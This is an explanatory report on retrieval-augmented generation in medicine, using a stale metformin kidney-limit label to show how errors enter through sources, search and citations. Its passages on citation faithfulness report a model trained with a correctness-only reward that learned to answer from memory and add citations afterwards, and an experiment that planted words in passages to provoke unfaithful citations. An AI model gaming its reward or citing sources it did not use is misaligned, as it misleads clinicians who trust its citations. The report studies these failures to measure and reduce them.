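# Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine: tracing wrong answers to their sources in text and in structured knowledge

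## What it means to trace an answer to its source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches material from an outside collection and gives it to a language model before the model answers a question. In medicine the collection may hold drug labels, treatment guidelines, journal articles or a hospital's own records. The system can record what it fetched, so a reader who doubts an answer can check the source, and whoever finds a mistake there can in principle correct it for every later reader. How well this works depends on each step between the source and the answer.

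A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. During training, a program goes through an enormous body of writing and adjusts the weights slightly to improve each prediction. The trained model answers a question by generating a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model on its own can draw only on its training data and the text in the user's request.

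A model's memory is what it can state from training alone, and mistakes that come from it are hard to trace. Facts about metformin, a common diabetes drug, are stored in the same weights as English grammar and the capitals of South America. Each training text changes many weights slightly, and the weights don't record which documents changed them. Nobody can look up an entry for metformin in the model, check its source and delete it. Asking the model for its source doesn't help much either, because the reply is also predicted text.

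Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they connected a language model with 400 million weights to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They wanted a second store of knowledge that people could read and edit directly, because knowledge stored in a model's weights is hard to inspect and revise.

### From a collection to a cited answer

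Before anyone asks a question, someone chooses the documents, and software cuts them into passages, short pieces that the system stores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Cutting can make an answer harder to trace. A drug label usually gives its date in one place and its limits for patients with kidney disease in another, so the model may receive the limits without the date.

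When a question arrives, an encoder also turns it into numbers, and the system ranks the passages by how closely they match the question. It keeps the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k. Lewis and colleagues trained their models with five or ten. Software then joins the selected passages and the question into a single text, the prompt, from which the model generates an answer.

Most medical systems add citations, usually a number or link after each statement. In some systems, the model generates the citation as part of its text, predicting it the same way it predicts the other words. In others, separate software looks for a matching source once the answer is complete. Either method can produce a wrong citation.

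### A wrong answer about metformin

In a constructed example, a doctor asks a RAG system whether a 60-year-old man with type 2 diabetes can take metformin. His blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, is 1.6 mg/dL, and nothing else in his record counts against the drug. The system answers that metformin is contraindicated, meaning he must not take it, and cites a drug label. The label is genuine and the cited passage addresses this exact point, but the answer is wrong because the label predates a 2016 rule change.

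The old rule existed because metformin leaves the body through the kidneys, and if it builds up it can contribute to lactic acidosis, an excess of lactic acid in the blood. The 2008 label for Glucophage, a brand of metformin, on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website puts the incidence at about 3 cases per 100,000 patient-years, with about half of them fatal. Much of the worry came from phenformin, an older, related drug that left the US market in 1977, according to *Lactic acidosis incidence with metformin in patients with type 2 diabetes*. The Glucophage label therefore ruled out patients with kidney disease or dysfunction, and gave a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more in men as a sign of it. The man in the case has a creatinine of 1.6, which is above that threshold.

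In April 2016 the FDA (2016) announced that its review of the evidence had found metformin safe in patients with mild kidney impairment and in some with moderate impairment. It also changed the measure of kidney function on labels from creatinine alone to the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which approximates how much blood the kidneys filter per minute and accounts for factors such as age and sex.

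| | Label before the change | Labels since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of kidney function | Mainly creatinine, in mg/dL | eGFR, in mL/min/1.73 m² |
| Contraindicated | 1.5 or more in men, 1.4 or more in women | Below 30 |
| Starting not recommended | No separate band | 30 to 45 |
| Already taking it | Stop if there is evidence of kidney impairment | Weigh benefits and risks if eGFR falls below 45; stop below 30 |
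| The man in the case | 1.6: contraindicated | About 49: not contraindicated |

The figure of 49 comes from the equation that the foundation recommends for adults in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 it reduces to

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

and with a creatinine of 1.6 and an age of 60 that gives 142 × 0.501 × 0.689, or about 49. The FDA prescribes no particular equation for metformin, a gap that *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* (2026) points out, so another laboratory might report a somewhat different number from the same blood sample.

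A correct answer would tell the doctor that the man's kidney function does not rule out metformin, but that he needs an eGFR test at least once a year. It should also say that the patient must stop the drug before or at the time of any scan with iodinated contrast dye, because the FDA asks this of patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60. An answer that approved metformin without these conditions would be wrong in a different way.

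### Three questions behind the word "traceable"

Ngo and colleagues write that RAG lets people trace where a model's output came from, because the system can display the documents it "retrieved and used" to generate the answer. Saxena and Gaur (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation*, take nearly the opposite view, that users of an ordinary RAG system cannot verify which passages shaped the answer. The two views are closer than they look, because a system can show what it retrieved, but showing what the model used is much harder. The word "traceable" covers both, as well as whether the source supports the answer at all.

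The software that assembles the prompt can log the exact list of passages given to the model, so identifying those sources doesn't require examining the model's inner workings. In the metformin case, the list would include the old label.

A claim here is a single checkable statement within an answer, and it has citation support if the cited source backs it. A reader can judge this by comparing the two texts. The old Glucophage label supports the claim that a man with a creatinine of 1.6 must not take metformin, so a doctor who checked only the citation would not catch the error. Support does not depend on how the system produced the answer, so a textbook that the model never received could support the claim equally well.

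Citation faithfulness means that the model used the cited source to produce the claim, and neither the log nor the side-by-side reading can establish it. Metformin labels carried a kidney contraindication from the drug's US approval in 1995, so the old creatinine limit had two decades to spread through the kind of text that developers train models on. The model might have answered "contraindicated" even with no label in its prompt, and then cited the label because it matched the answer. If so, an editor who deleted the old label from the collection would still get the same wrong answer, perhaps with a new citation.

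Lewis and colleagues already had evidence that memory takes part. On one set of general-knowledge questions, their system answered 11.8% correctly among those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Memory need not explain all of these, because a passage can hold clues to an answer without stating it. A closer look at a single output is more telling. Given the name Hemingway and five retrieved passages, the system had to write a quiz clue. The version they examined computed each next token roughly as

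p(token) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(token | question, passage, text so far)

with the sum running over the top-k passages. This let the researchers estimate how much each passage contributed at each token. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* dominated at the start of the title, and then the contributions evened out, as if the rest of the title no longer depended on any one passage. A comparable model without retrieval, given only the opening words "The Sun", completed the title from memory.

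So a passage can prompt a statement that the model then completes from memory. The formula shows this more generally, since the model's weights determine the last factor in every term of the sum. Systems that place all the passages in one prompt do not even provide the sum's breakdown by passage.

### Where an error can enter

A wrong answer can start in the source, the search, the model's reading of the passages, or the citation. Each kind of error needs a different fix, even though the doctor may see the same wording in every case.

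A source may have been wrong from the start, or it may be stale, like the old metformin label, which was correct when written but has since been superseded. Lewis and colleagues measured the effect of staleness by asking a system that retrieved from Wikipedia who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when its copy of Wikipedia was from the same year as the question. The same model named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly when it used the 2016 copy.

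Stale medical text is also harder to spot than an old encyclopedia. *Metformin Hydrochloride Tablets USP* (Hunter et al., 2018), an appendix to a journal article, reprints a generic manufacturer's label that still includes the creatinine limits. The reprint date at the bottom of its pages is July 2018, more than two years after the FDA's announcement, so a program that preferred the most recent document would choose it over the FDA's 2016 notice.

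The search can fail even when the collection holds a current label alongside the old one. The doctor's question and the old label's kidney passage both mention creatinine and a value in mg/dL, while the current passage uses eGFR. The outdated passage may well be the closer match, and the current one may then fall outside the top-k, in which case the model never receives the rule it needs.

Sometimes the system retrieves the right passage and the answer is still wrong. The model might never convert 1.6 mg/dL to an eGFR, or might apply the guidance for an eGFR of 30 to 45 to a patient whose eGFR is 49. It might turn "starting is not recommended" into "contraindicated", which is stronger. Or it might follow the old limit it learned in training instead of the current text in the prompt. These are all reading errors, and improving the collection would not reliably remove them.

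A citation can fail to support an answer whether the answer is right or wrong. A system might correctly state that a man with an eGFR of 49 can take metformin but cite the old label, and a careful doctor who opens the source would then have reason to reject a correct answer. It is more dangerous for the system to repeat the outdated claim that he cannot and link to the FDA's 2016 notice, which contradicts it, because readers who see the agency's name and do not click will trust the answer more than they should.

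### The same fact as text and as a record

The sources so far have been prose. Structured knowledge consists of facts stored as separate records with identifiers and defined relations, as in a database. One common form is the triple, a single fact written as subject, relation and object. The FDA's current limit looks like this in both forms:

| Form | The fact |
|---|---|
| Text | Metformin is contraindicated in patients with an eGFR below 30 mL/min/1.73 m². |
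| Triple | metformin → is contraindicated below an eGFR of → 30 mL/min/1.73 m² |

A knowledge graph is a collection of triples in which shared subjects and objects link the facts. In Saxena and Gaur's example from mental health, adverse childhood experience increases the risk of sleep disorder, and sleep disorder maintains depression. "Sleep disorder" is the object of one triple and the subject of the next, so a program can follow the chain and list every link.

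Real drug labels mix the two forms. The file for A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2026) stores the active substance as a code, 9100L32L2N, the strength as the number 1000 with the unit mg, and the effective date as a date. A query for that code can find every product whose record contains it, whatever its brand name. But the same file gives the kidney limit in ordinary sentences. Before a query can compare a patient's eGFR with the number 30, a person or a program has to interpret those sentences and write the triple. Text from elsewhere also needs entity linking, which matches a name such as "Glucophage" to the identifier of the thing it refers to.

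Structured knowledge makes tracing easier because it stores each fact separately. A database can attach provenance to each triple, including the label it came from and that label's date, whereas a 100-word passage may contain several claims and only one reference. If the old creatinine limit were a record with the 2008 label as its source, an editor could find it, see its age and mark it as superseded. A database query can also return its derivation, meaning the stored facts that produced the answer and how they were combined, which a RAG system over prose does not supply. If a language model then puts the answer into words, its memory can again affect what the doctor reads.

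## How encoders find passages

The old metformin label can reach the model's prompt only if the search ranks it near the top. Most RAG systems rank passages by comparing vectors, the lists of numbers that encoders produce. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes the design that many of these systems still follow.

### From a document to a ranked list

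Software first splits the documents into passages. Karpukhin and colleagues found that passages of a fixed length worked better than natural paragraphs. They also put the article's title at the front of each passage, so that text from the middle of an article still named its subject. Medical systems often let neighboring passages overlap, so that a cut is less likely to separate a drug from its warning. *Improving medical reasoning through retrieval and self-reflection with retrieval-augmented large language models*, for example, used 128-word passages, each sharing 32 words with the next. A developer could add a label's revision date to the front of each passage, as with the title. The model would then receive the date along with the kidney limits, but the encoder would treat the date as ordinary text and would not use it to rank one label above another.

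The encoder then turns each passage into a vector, which in Karpukhin and colleagues' system is a list of 768 numbers. Nobody assigns what each position in the list means. The system encodes the passages once, in advance, and stores the vectors in an index that can quickly find those closest to a given vector. This makes it practical to search very large collections. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), for example, uses 16.2 million abstracts from PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical articles.

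When a question arrives, a second encoder, trained together with the first, turns it into a vector of the same length. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d

Here E_Q and E_P are the question and passage encoders, and d is the number of positions. Some systems use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. If every vector has length 1, the two measures are the same.

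The system sorts the passages by score and returns the top k, even if none of them helps. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged only 21.8% of the returned passages relevant when k was 16.

### What the training rewards

An encoder learns from examples which texts should have similar vectors. Each example has a question q, a relevant passage p⁺ and several passages p⁻ that count as irrelevant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the contrastive loss:

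L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) ÷ ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is the relevant passage's share of the total. If the relevant passage scores 2 and a single irrelevant one scores 1, the share is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the relevant passage's score rises to 4, the share becomes 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. The loss therefore falls as the passage marked relevant scores further above the others. The formula has no term for whether a passage is true or current.

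Training and testing an encoder both depend on which passages count as irrelevant. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on 128 questions at a time and, for each question, used the passages that belonged to the other 127 as the irrelevant ones. Most of these are easy to reject because they cover unrelated topics, so the researchers added one harder passage per question, which shared many of the question's words but didn't contain the answer. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) reports the same issue in building a medical test, where many encoders scored almost perfectly when the wrong answers were random. Labels can also be wrong. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) re-judged two existing Chinese test sets and found averages of 9 and 19 relevant passages per question that had been labeled irrelevant.

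Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained MedCPT, the best-known medical encoder, on 255 million pairs of a PubMed search and an article that someone clicked on afterwards. They weighted each pair in proportion to log₂(clicks + 1), so a pair with 1,000 clicks counts about ten times as much as a pair with one. A click is a reasonable sign that an article looked relevant to the person searching, but it is little evidence of whether the article was right or whether a later one had replaced it.

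### How the old label wins

A small example with invented vectors shows how the metformin search can go wrong. The question is whether a man with a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL can take metformin. Each vector has three positions and a length of 1, and the positions are named only to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Text | Metformin | Kidney limits | Creatinine | Score against the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
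| The doctor's question | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.60 | |
| 2008 Glucophage label | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.979 |
| Generic label with the old limits | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.941 |
| Current label, which uses eGFR | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.768 |

The 2008 label's score is 0.64 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.979. Without the last product, which comes from the shared word "creatinine", it would be 0.595, and the current label would score higher. If k is 2, the model receives two outdated labels that agree, but not the current rule.

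The wording of the question matters just as much. Suppose the doctor had first converted the creatinine to an eGFR of 49 and asked about that instead. The question vector would be (0.80, 0.60, 0.00), and the current label would score 0.960 and the 2008 label 0.744.

A good encoder might place "eGFR" close to "creatinine" and avoid the mistake, but real encoders rely on shared words. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents from Wikipedia text and found that encoders scored a document higher when it used the same form of a name as the question. The encoders also favored short documents, repeated names and answers near the beginning. In the hardest test, one document repeated the name in the question without giving the answer, while the other gave the answer between unrelated sentences. The best of eight retrieval models scored the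 document with the answer higher in only 8% of 250 pairs. The researchers designed that test to combine several weaknesses, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary searches fail.

### Keyword search, reranking and searches run by a model

BM25, the standard method of keyword search, needs no encoder. It adds up a score for each word t in the question:

BM25(q, p) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, p) × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [ f(t, p) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of p ÷ average length) ]

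IDF(t) is larger for words that few passages contain, and f(t, p) is the number of times word t occurs in passage p. k₁ limits how much repetition can add to the score, and b controls the penalty for long passages. Karpukhin and colleagues set k₁ to 0.9 and b to 0.4.

For 78.4% of questions from Google users, Karpukhin and colleagues' encoders placed a passage containing the answer in the top 20, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on a set of questions whose writers had been looking at the passage and so reused its words. On five biomedical test sets, Jin and colleagues report a higher average ranking score for BM25 (0.454 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for MedCPT's encoders (0.443) or Karpukhin and colleagues' encoders (0.209).

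Hybrid search combines the two kinds of score. Karpukhin and colleagues added 1.1 times the dot product to the BM25 score. This helps when one method misses a passage that the other finds, such as one that uses a brand name in place of "metformin". It wouldn't help the doctor in the example, because the word "creatinine" also raises the old label's BM25 score.

Reranking adds a second, slower step. A cross-encoder is a network that reads the question and one passage together, so it can relate each word of the question to each word of the passage before producing a single score. Because it can't compute anything before the question arrives, systems apply it only to the best results of the first search. Jin and colleagues trained one on difficult cases from MedCPT's search results, and it raised MedCPT's average from 0.443 to 0.510. A reranker can't recover a passage that the first search missed.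 It may also leave the old metformin label on top, because that label answers the doctor's question, though with a rule that no longer applies.

A language model can also run the search itself. It can write queries, read the results and search again, so it could convert the creatinine to an eGFR and find the current label. Or it can choose a section to open, such as "Contraindications", from a document's table of contents. Anyone checking the search later can read these queries and choices, but the model can get any of them wrong.

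All of these methods are in use in 2026, often together:

- Irany and Akwafuo (2026), in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a biomedical system from commercial services, with hybrid search and a reranker. They tried it on only five documents, so the study shows what developers can buy more than how well it works.
- Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, a team at GE HealthCare, searched PubMed with BM25 and reranked the results with MedCPT's cross-encoder.
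- *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) describes BM25 and general-purpose encoders as still competitive in medicine.
- Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, built new French medical encoders, though they tested them on recognizing terms and classifying texts, not on search.
- Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, had already noted the rise of search agents, which are language models that run their own searches. Commercial assistants now routinely search the web this way.

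### What a search log can explain

A search log can record each passage the system returned, along with its rank and score. In the metformin example, the log shows that the model received two old labels. If the developer saves more than the top-k results, it also shows that the current label was in the collection and ranked third.

An encoder's scores are harder to explain than BM25's. A BM25 score splits into one part per word, so a developer can see exactly how much "creatinine" added. A dot product splits into one part per position in the vector, but the positions of a real vector have no names. If a passage scores highly because of position 412, nobody can say what that position stands for. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that MedCPT's similarity scores are "not explainable". A score of 0.979 also doesn't mean a 98% chance that the passage is relevant.

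Fayyaz and colleagues used a method that partly explains a document's score by estimating how much each pair of words, one from the question and one from the document, contributed to it. In the metformin search, this method might show that "creatinine" contributed heavily, but not why training gave that word so much weight. A simpler check is to change one word of the question, run the search again and compare the two lists of results.

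### Negation, numbers and similar names

When an encoder summarizes a whole passage in a single vector, a small word that reverses the passage's meaning may barely change the vector. For example, "metformin is contraindicated" and "metformin is not contraindicated" have the same topic and share almost all their words.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, measured this with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair comes with two questions, one for each document, and a system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ranking would earn 25%.

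| Type of search | Best result in van den Elsen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Keyword search (TF-IDF, a relative of BM25) | 2.0% |
| Single-vector encoders | 39.0% (the next best reached 22.6%) |
| Cross-encoders | 65.2% |
| Language models used as rerankers | 77.3% |

Most encoders scored below chance because they ranked the same document first for both questions, which earns nothing.

Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, placed such pairs among many other passages. Hybrid search ranked the right passage above its near-copy for 52.3% of questions, where chance is 50%. A cross-encoder raised this to 69.8% and a language model to 77.5%. They also trained a ranking program on the pairs alone. It reached 56.6%, which is a small improvement over hybrid search if only the pairs are compared, but it moved the right passage from an average rank of 4 to 92, where no ordinary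 top-k would include it.

Sahoo and colleagues encountered this problem in a competition that asked for PubMed articles contradicting a given statement. In their trials on a smaller set of scientific claims, a complex encoder-based search scored 0.023 out of 1 at finding contradictions, while a BM25-based search scored 0.750. The higher score is compatible with the 2% for keyword search in the table because Sahoo and colleagues used BM25 only to collect 1,000 candidates. They then kept sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of" and had another model decide which ones contradicted the statement.

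Encoders do little better with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen encoders on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% or 5%. The encoders chose correctly 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For numbers with one decimal place, the format of a creatinine of 1.6, the average was 51.5%. The sentences were synthetic and about finance, but an encoder that can't reliably tell whether 20 is more than 15 is unlikely to tell whether a patient is above or below a kidney limit.

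Encoders can also confuse similar names. Jin and colleagues note that a search for the gene MAP3K3 in MedCPT also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. Drug names could be confused in the same way. A question about metformin and lactic acidosis might retrieve passages about phenformin, an older related drug. Keyword search treats the two names as unrelated words, which is one reason to keep it in a hybrid system. Diseases with similar symptoms are harder to separate because the passages describing them share much of their vocabulary. *Decisions by Discrimination* (2026) argues that in such cases the model needs evidence that favors one plausible option over another, not just a relevant passage.

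### Sets of passages that no question can retrieve

Better training can reduce these errors, but Weller and colleagues proved a limit that training can't remove. They considered n passages with vectors of length 1, and required that for every set of k passages, exactly those passages should rank highest for some question. They also required each passage in the set to score at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it.

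Under those conditions, two questions that retrieve different sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart. If one draws a ball of radius γ around each question vector, the balls don't overlap, and all of them lie inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes limits how many can fit:

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of sets of k passages that can be chosen from n. For 10 million passages and a score gap of 0.2, each vector needs at least 61 numbers if k is 10, 521 if k is 100 and 4,257 if k is 1,000. The same formula gives a minimum of 63 for the top 10 of 16.2 million PubMed abstracts. Encoders commonly use 768, so the proof alone doesn't show that an ordinary medical search is impossible.

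In practice, encoders need many more numbers than this minimum. Weller and colleagues had a program adjust the vectors, which did not have to represent language, until every pair of documents was retrievable. For 100 documents, it needed more than 18 numbers per vector, although the formula gives a minimum of only 4. Extending their results to 768 numbers per vector gives a ceiling of about 1.7 million documents, roughly a tenth of the PubMed abstracts, but this is a long extrapolation from small cases.

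The researchers also built a test from 50,000 short descriptions of invented people, with questions such as who likes apples. Each question had two correct documents, and leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. BM25 was nearly perfect, but its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms in a smaller, 46-document version. A language model given all 46 original documents at once answered all 1,000 questions correctly, but PubMed is too large to fit in a prompt. Vectors of only 12 numbers could solve the 46-document version when the numbers were adjusted freely, so the encoders' failures there must come partly from how they represent language.

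A full answer about the man in the metformin case needs at least two passages, one with the kidney limit and one with the instruction about contrast dye. The proof shows that some combinations of passages can't be retrieved together from a large enough collection, but not which ones. If this pair were one of them, the log would show only that one passage had ranked too low.

### When the patient's details change the search

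A question's vector reflects all of its words, including those that describe the patient. *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* (2026) tested the effect of changing only the patients' demographic details in questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The researchers gave the original and altered questions to three medical RAG systems and two language models without retrieval.

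The RAG systems were substantially more sensitive to the changes. Their searches often replaced clinically relevant documents with ones that matched the patient's demographic group but were irrelevant to the medical problem. This happened even when the collection wasn't strongly unbalanced between groups, so the researchers attributed it more to the vectors than to the choice of documents. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) had also found demographic differences in both retrieval and the correctness of answers.

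The 2026 study calls for encoders whose vectors don't change with demographic details. That would suit questions where those details are irrelevant, but some questions depend on them. The equation that turns the man's creatinine into an eGFR, for example, uses his age and sex, so a system would have to keep them for the calculation even if it left them out of the search. The researchers also tried using a classifier to filter out irrelevant documents after the search, which helped only partly. Such a filter can't restore a relevant passage that an irrelevant one displaced from the top-k.

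## Whether the answer came from the retrieved source or from the model's memory

A correct citation doesn't show whether the model used the cited passage or answered from memory. An editor who wants to correct the metformin answer needs to know which it did, because deleting the old label can help only if the model relied on it.

### How systems attach citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of system that add citations after the answer is complete. The model answers either from memory or after reading retrieved documents, and a separate search then supplies the citations, so they can't show how the model reached its answer. Citations that the model writes as part of its answer might show this, but they aren't guaranteed to.

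Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if it is also correct, meaning that it supports the claim. A correct citation can still be unfaithful if the model answers from memory and then cites a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization.

They tested for it with Command-R+, Cohere's 104-billion-weight model trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered questions from Google users and cited Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a few cited words from an answer and added them to an unrelated passage. In one case, they added the name Carl Weathers, from an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When the model answered again, it cited the Nixon passage for the actor's name.

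| Passage that received the planted words | How often the model then cited it for them |
|---|---|
| A random passage from another question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for a different statement | 290 of 525 (55%) |

The claim in the paper's abstract that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness" is broader than the experiment supports. The 57% is a share of planted passages, not of the citations that Command-R+ produces in normal use. The genuine passages also stayed in the prompt, so the model could have read the answer in one of them and then added a needless citation to the planted one. The test therefore shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. When the model received only planted text, it still produced the original statement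 in 14% to 21% of cases, perhaps from memory or perhaps because the planted words were a hint.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the experiment with a control that the original lacked. It also points out that the papers on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, report how good the answers are but not how many citations are faithful.

Training can make the problem worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to search guidelines, drug information, a knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts before answering medical questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When they rewarded only correctness, average accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.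 The researchers attribute this to the model learning to answer from memory and fill in the citations afterwards, which earned the same reward for less work.

They then rewarded a correct answer only if each claim's own citations supported that claim. The share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. But this check only compares each claim with the cited text, so a model would also pass if it answered from memory and then found a passage that supports the answer.

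### Removing passages and asking again

A more direct test is to take a passage away and see whether the model would still give the same answer. The usual measure is

effect of passage i = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. The model doesn't have to write a new answer each time, because software can compute how probable the old one would be with a different prompt. If the effect is large, the passage mattered. This method, called leave-one-out, needs one extra run for every passage, or for every sentence if the aim is to find the exact sentence.

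Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many pieces at once instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the retrieved text into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random set of sources to keep, each with a probability of one half, and compute the probability f(v) of the original answer. Here v is a list of ones and zeros, with vᵢ = 1 if source i stays in.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
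4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from the list:

log [ f(v) ÷ (1 − f(v)) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side is the logit of the probability, which can take any value rather than only values between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. The fit minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty, λ Σ |wᵢ|, which pushes most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the procedure, explains that the penalty lets the method work with fewer removals than there are sources.

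In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences. With 32 random removals, their method traced the answer to two of the sentences, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one. They also tested the method on questions about Wikipedia articles and on news summaries, using two small models. Removing the sentences it ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by the alternatives they tried, including attention and similarity of meaning.

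The method takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the original answer, although the runs can happen in parallel. It can also miss indirect use of a source. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, the age follows from the birth year the model has just written, so the method may find no source for it. Similarly, in the metformin case, once the model has written that the man's eGFR is 49, its next statement, that he can take the drug, may depend more on that figure than on the creatinine value in the prompt.

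If the model can produce a fact from memory, ContextCite may give a low score even to a passage that states it. The low score is correct for a test of where the answer came from, but it could confuse a reader who sees the fact in the passage.

### Two copies of the same stale fact

Removal tests have trouble when several passages contain the same information. In the earlier search example, the model received the 2008 Glucophage label and a generic label with the same old limits. Suppose it assigns these invented probabilities to the wrong answer, "contraindicated":

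| Passages in the prompt | Actual probability | Probability predicted by the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both old labels | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Only the 2008 label | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Only the generic label | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Leave-one-out compares the first row with the second and third. Removing either label changes the log probability by log(0.95 ÷ 0.94), or about 0.01, so each label appears harmless. Removing both changes it by log(0.95 ÷ 0.20), or about 1.56. An editor who tested the labels one at a time would conclude that the error came from the model's memory, even though the two labels together caused most of it.

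ContextCite does better here because it sometimes removes both labels in the same run. If all four combinations occur equally often, the fit without the penalty gives each label a weight of 2.17, which marks both as suspects. But the linear model fits badly. It predicts that removing one label would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.85, while the probability actually falls from 0.95 to 0.94. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn about this case and suggest holding back a few removals to check the predictions.

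More copies make the problem worse. If five labels repeat the old limit, random removal takes out all five in one run out of 32 on average. The chance that this never happens in 32 runs is (31/32)³², or about 36%, and every label would then again appear harmless.

Some methods use the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a passage over every order in which the passages could be added. For the two labels it also comes to 2.17 each. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable when computing time is limited, but less accurate than the Shapley value. Neither the Shapley value nor the linear weight shows that the labels are duplicates. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026), which compares AI models rather than passages, likewise proves that two identical contributors each receive a value of ½, although either could be removed without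 loss. A label's high score therefore doesn't mean that deleting it alone would change the answer. The practical remedy is to find all the passages that state the old limit and remove them together.

Long documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined questions about documents with text, tables and charts. When the fact that answered a question also appeared on another page, a keyword search returned both pages in its top five results half of the time. One method for building attribution tests tends to discard questions with repeated facts as ambiguous. It kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose fact appeared more than once. Tests built this way may make removal methods look more reliable than they would be on a collection of drug labels, where one manufacturer's text often resembles another's.

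### Looking inside the model

Other methods use the model's internal numbers. While a model writes, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights control how much information flows from each of them into the next prediction. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, built a system called ClinTrace that uses these weights to link each sentence of a medical summary to its source. For every output token t, it averages the attention on each source token i over all parts of the model:

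ā_t(i) = average over layers and heads of the attention from t to i

A head is one of the parallel units that compute attention within a layer. ClinTrace adds up ā_t(i) over each source sentence and assigns the token to the sentence with the highest total. If a large enough share of the tokens in an output sentence are assigned to the same source sentence, ClinTrace cites that sentence. The highest totals also serve as a groundedness score, and a low score means the model's attention was spread thinly.

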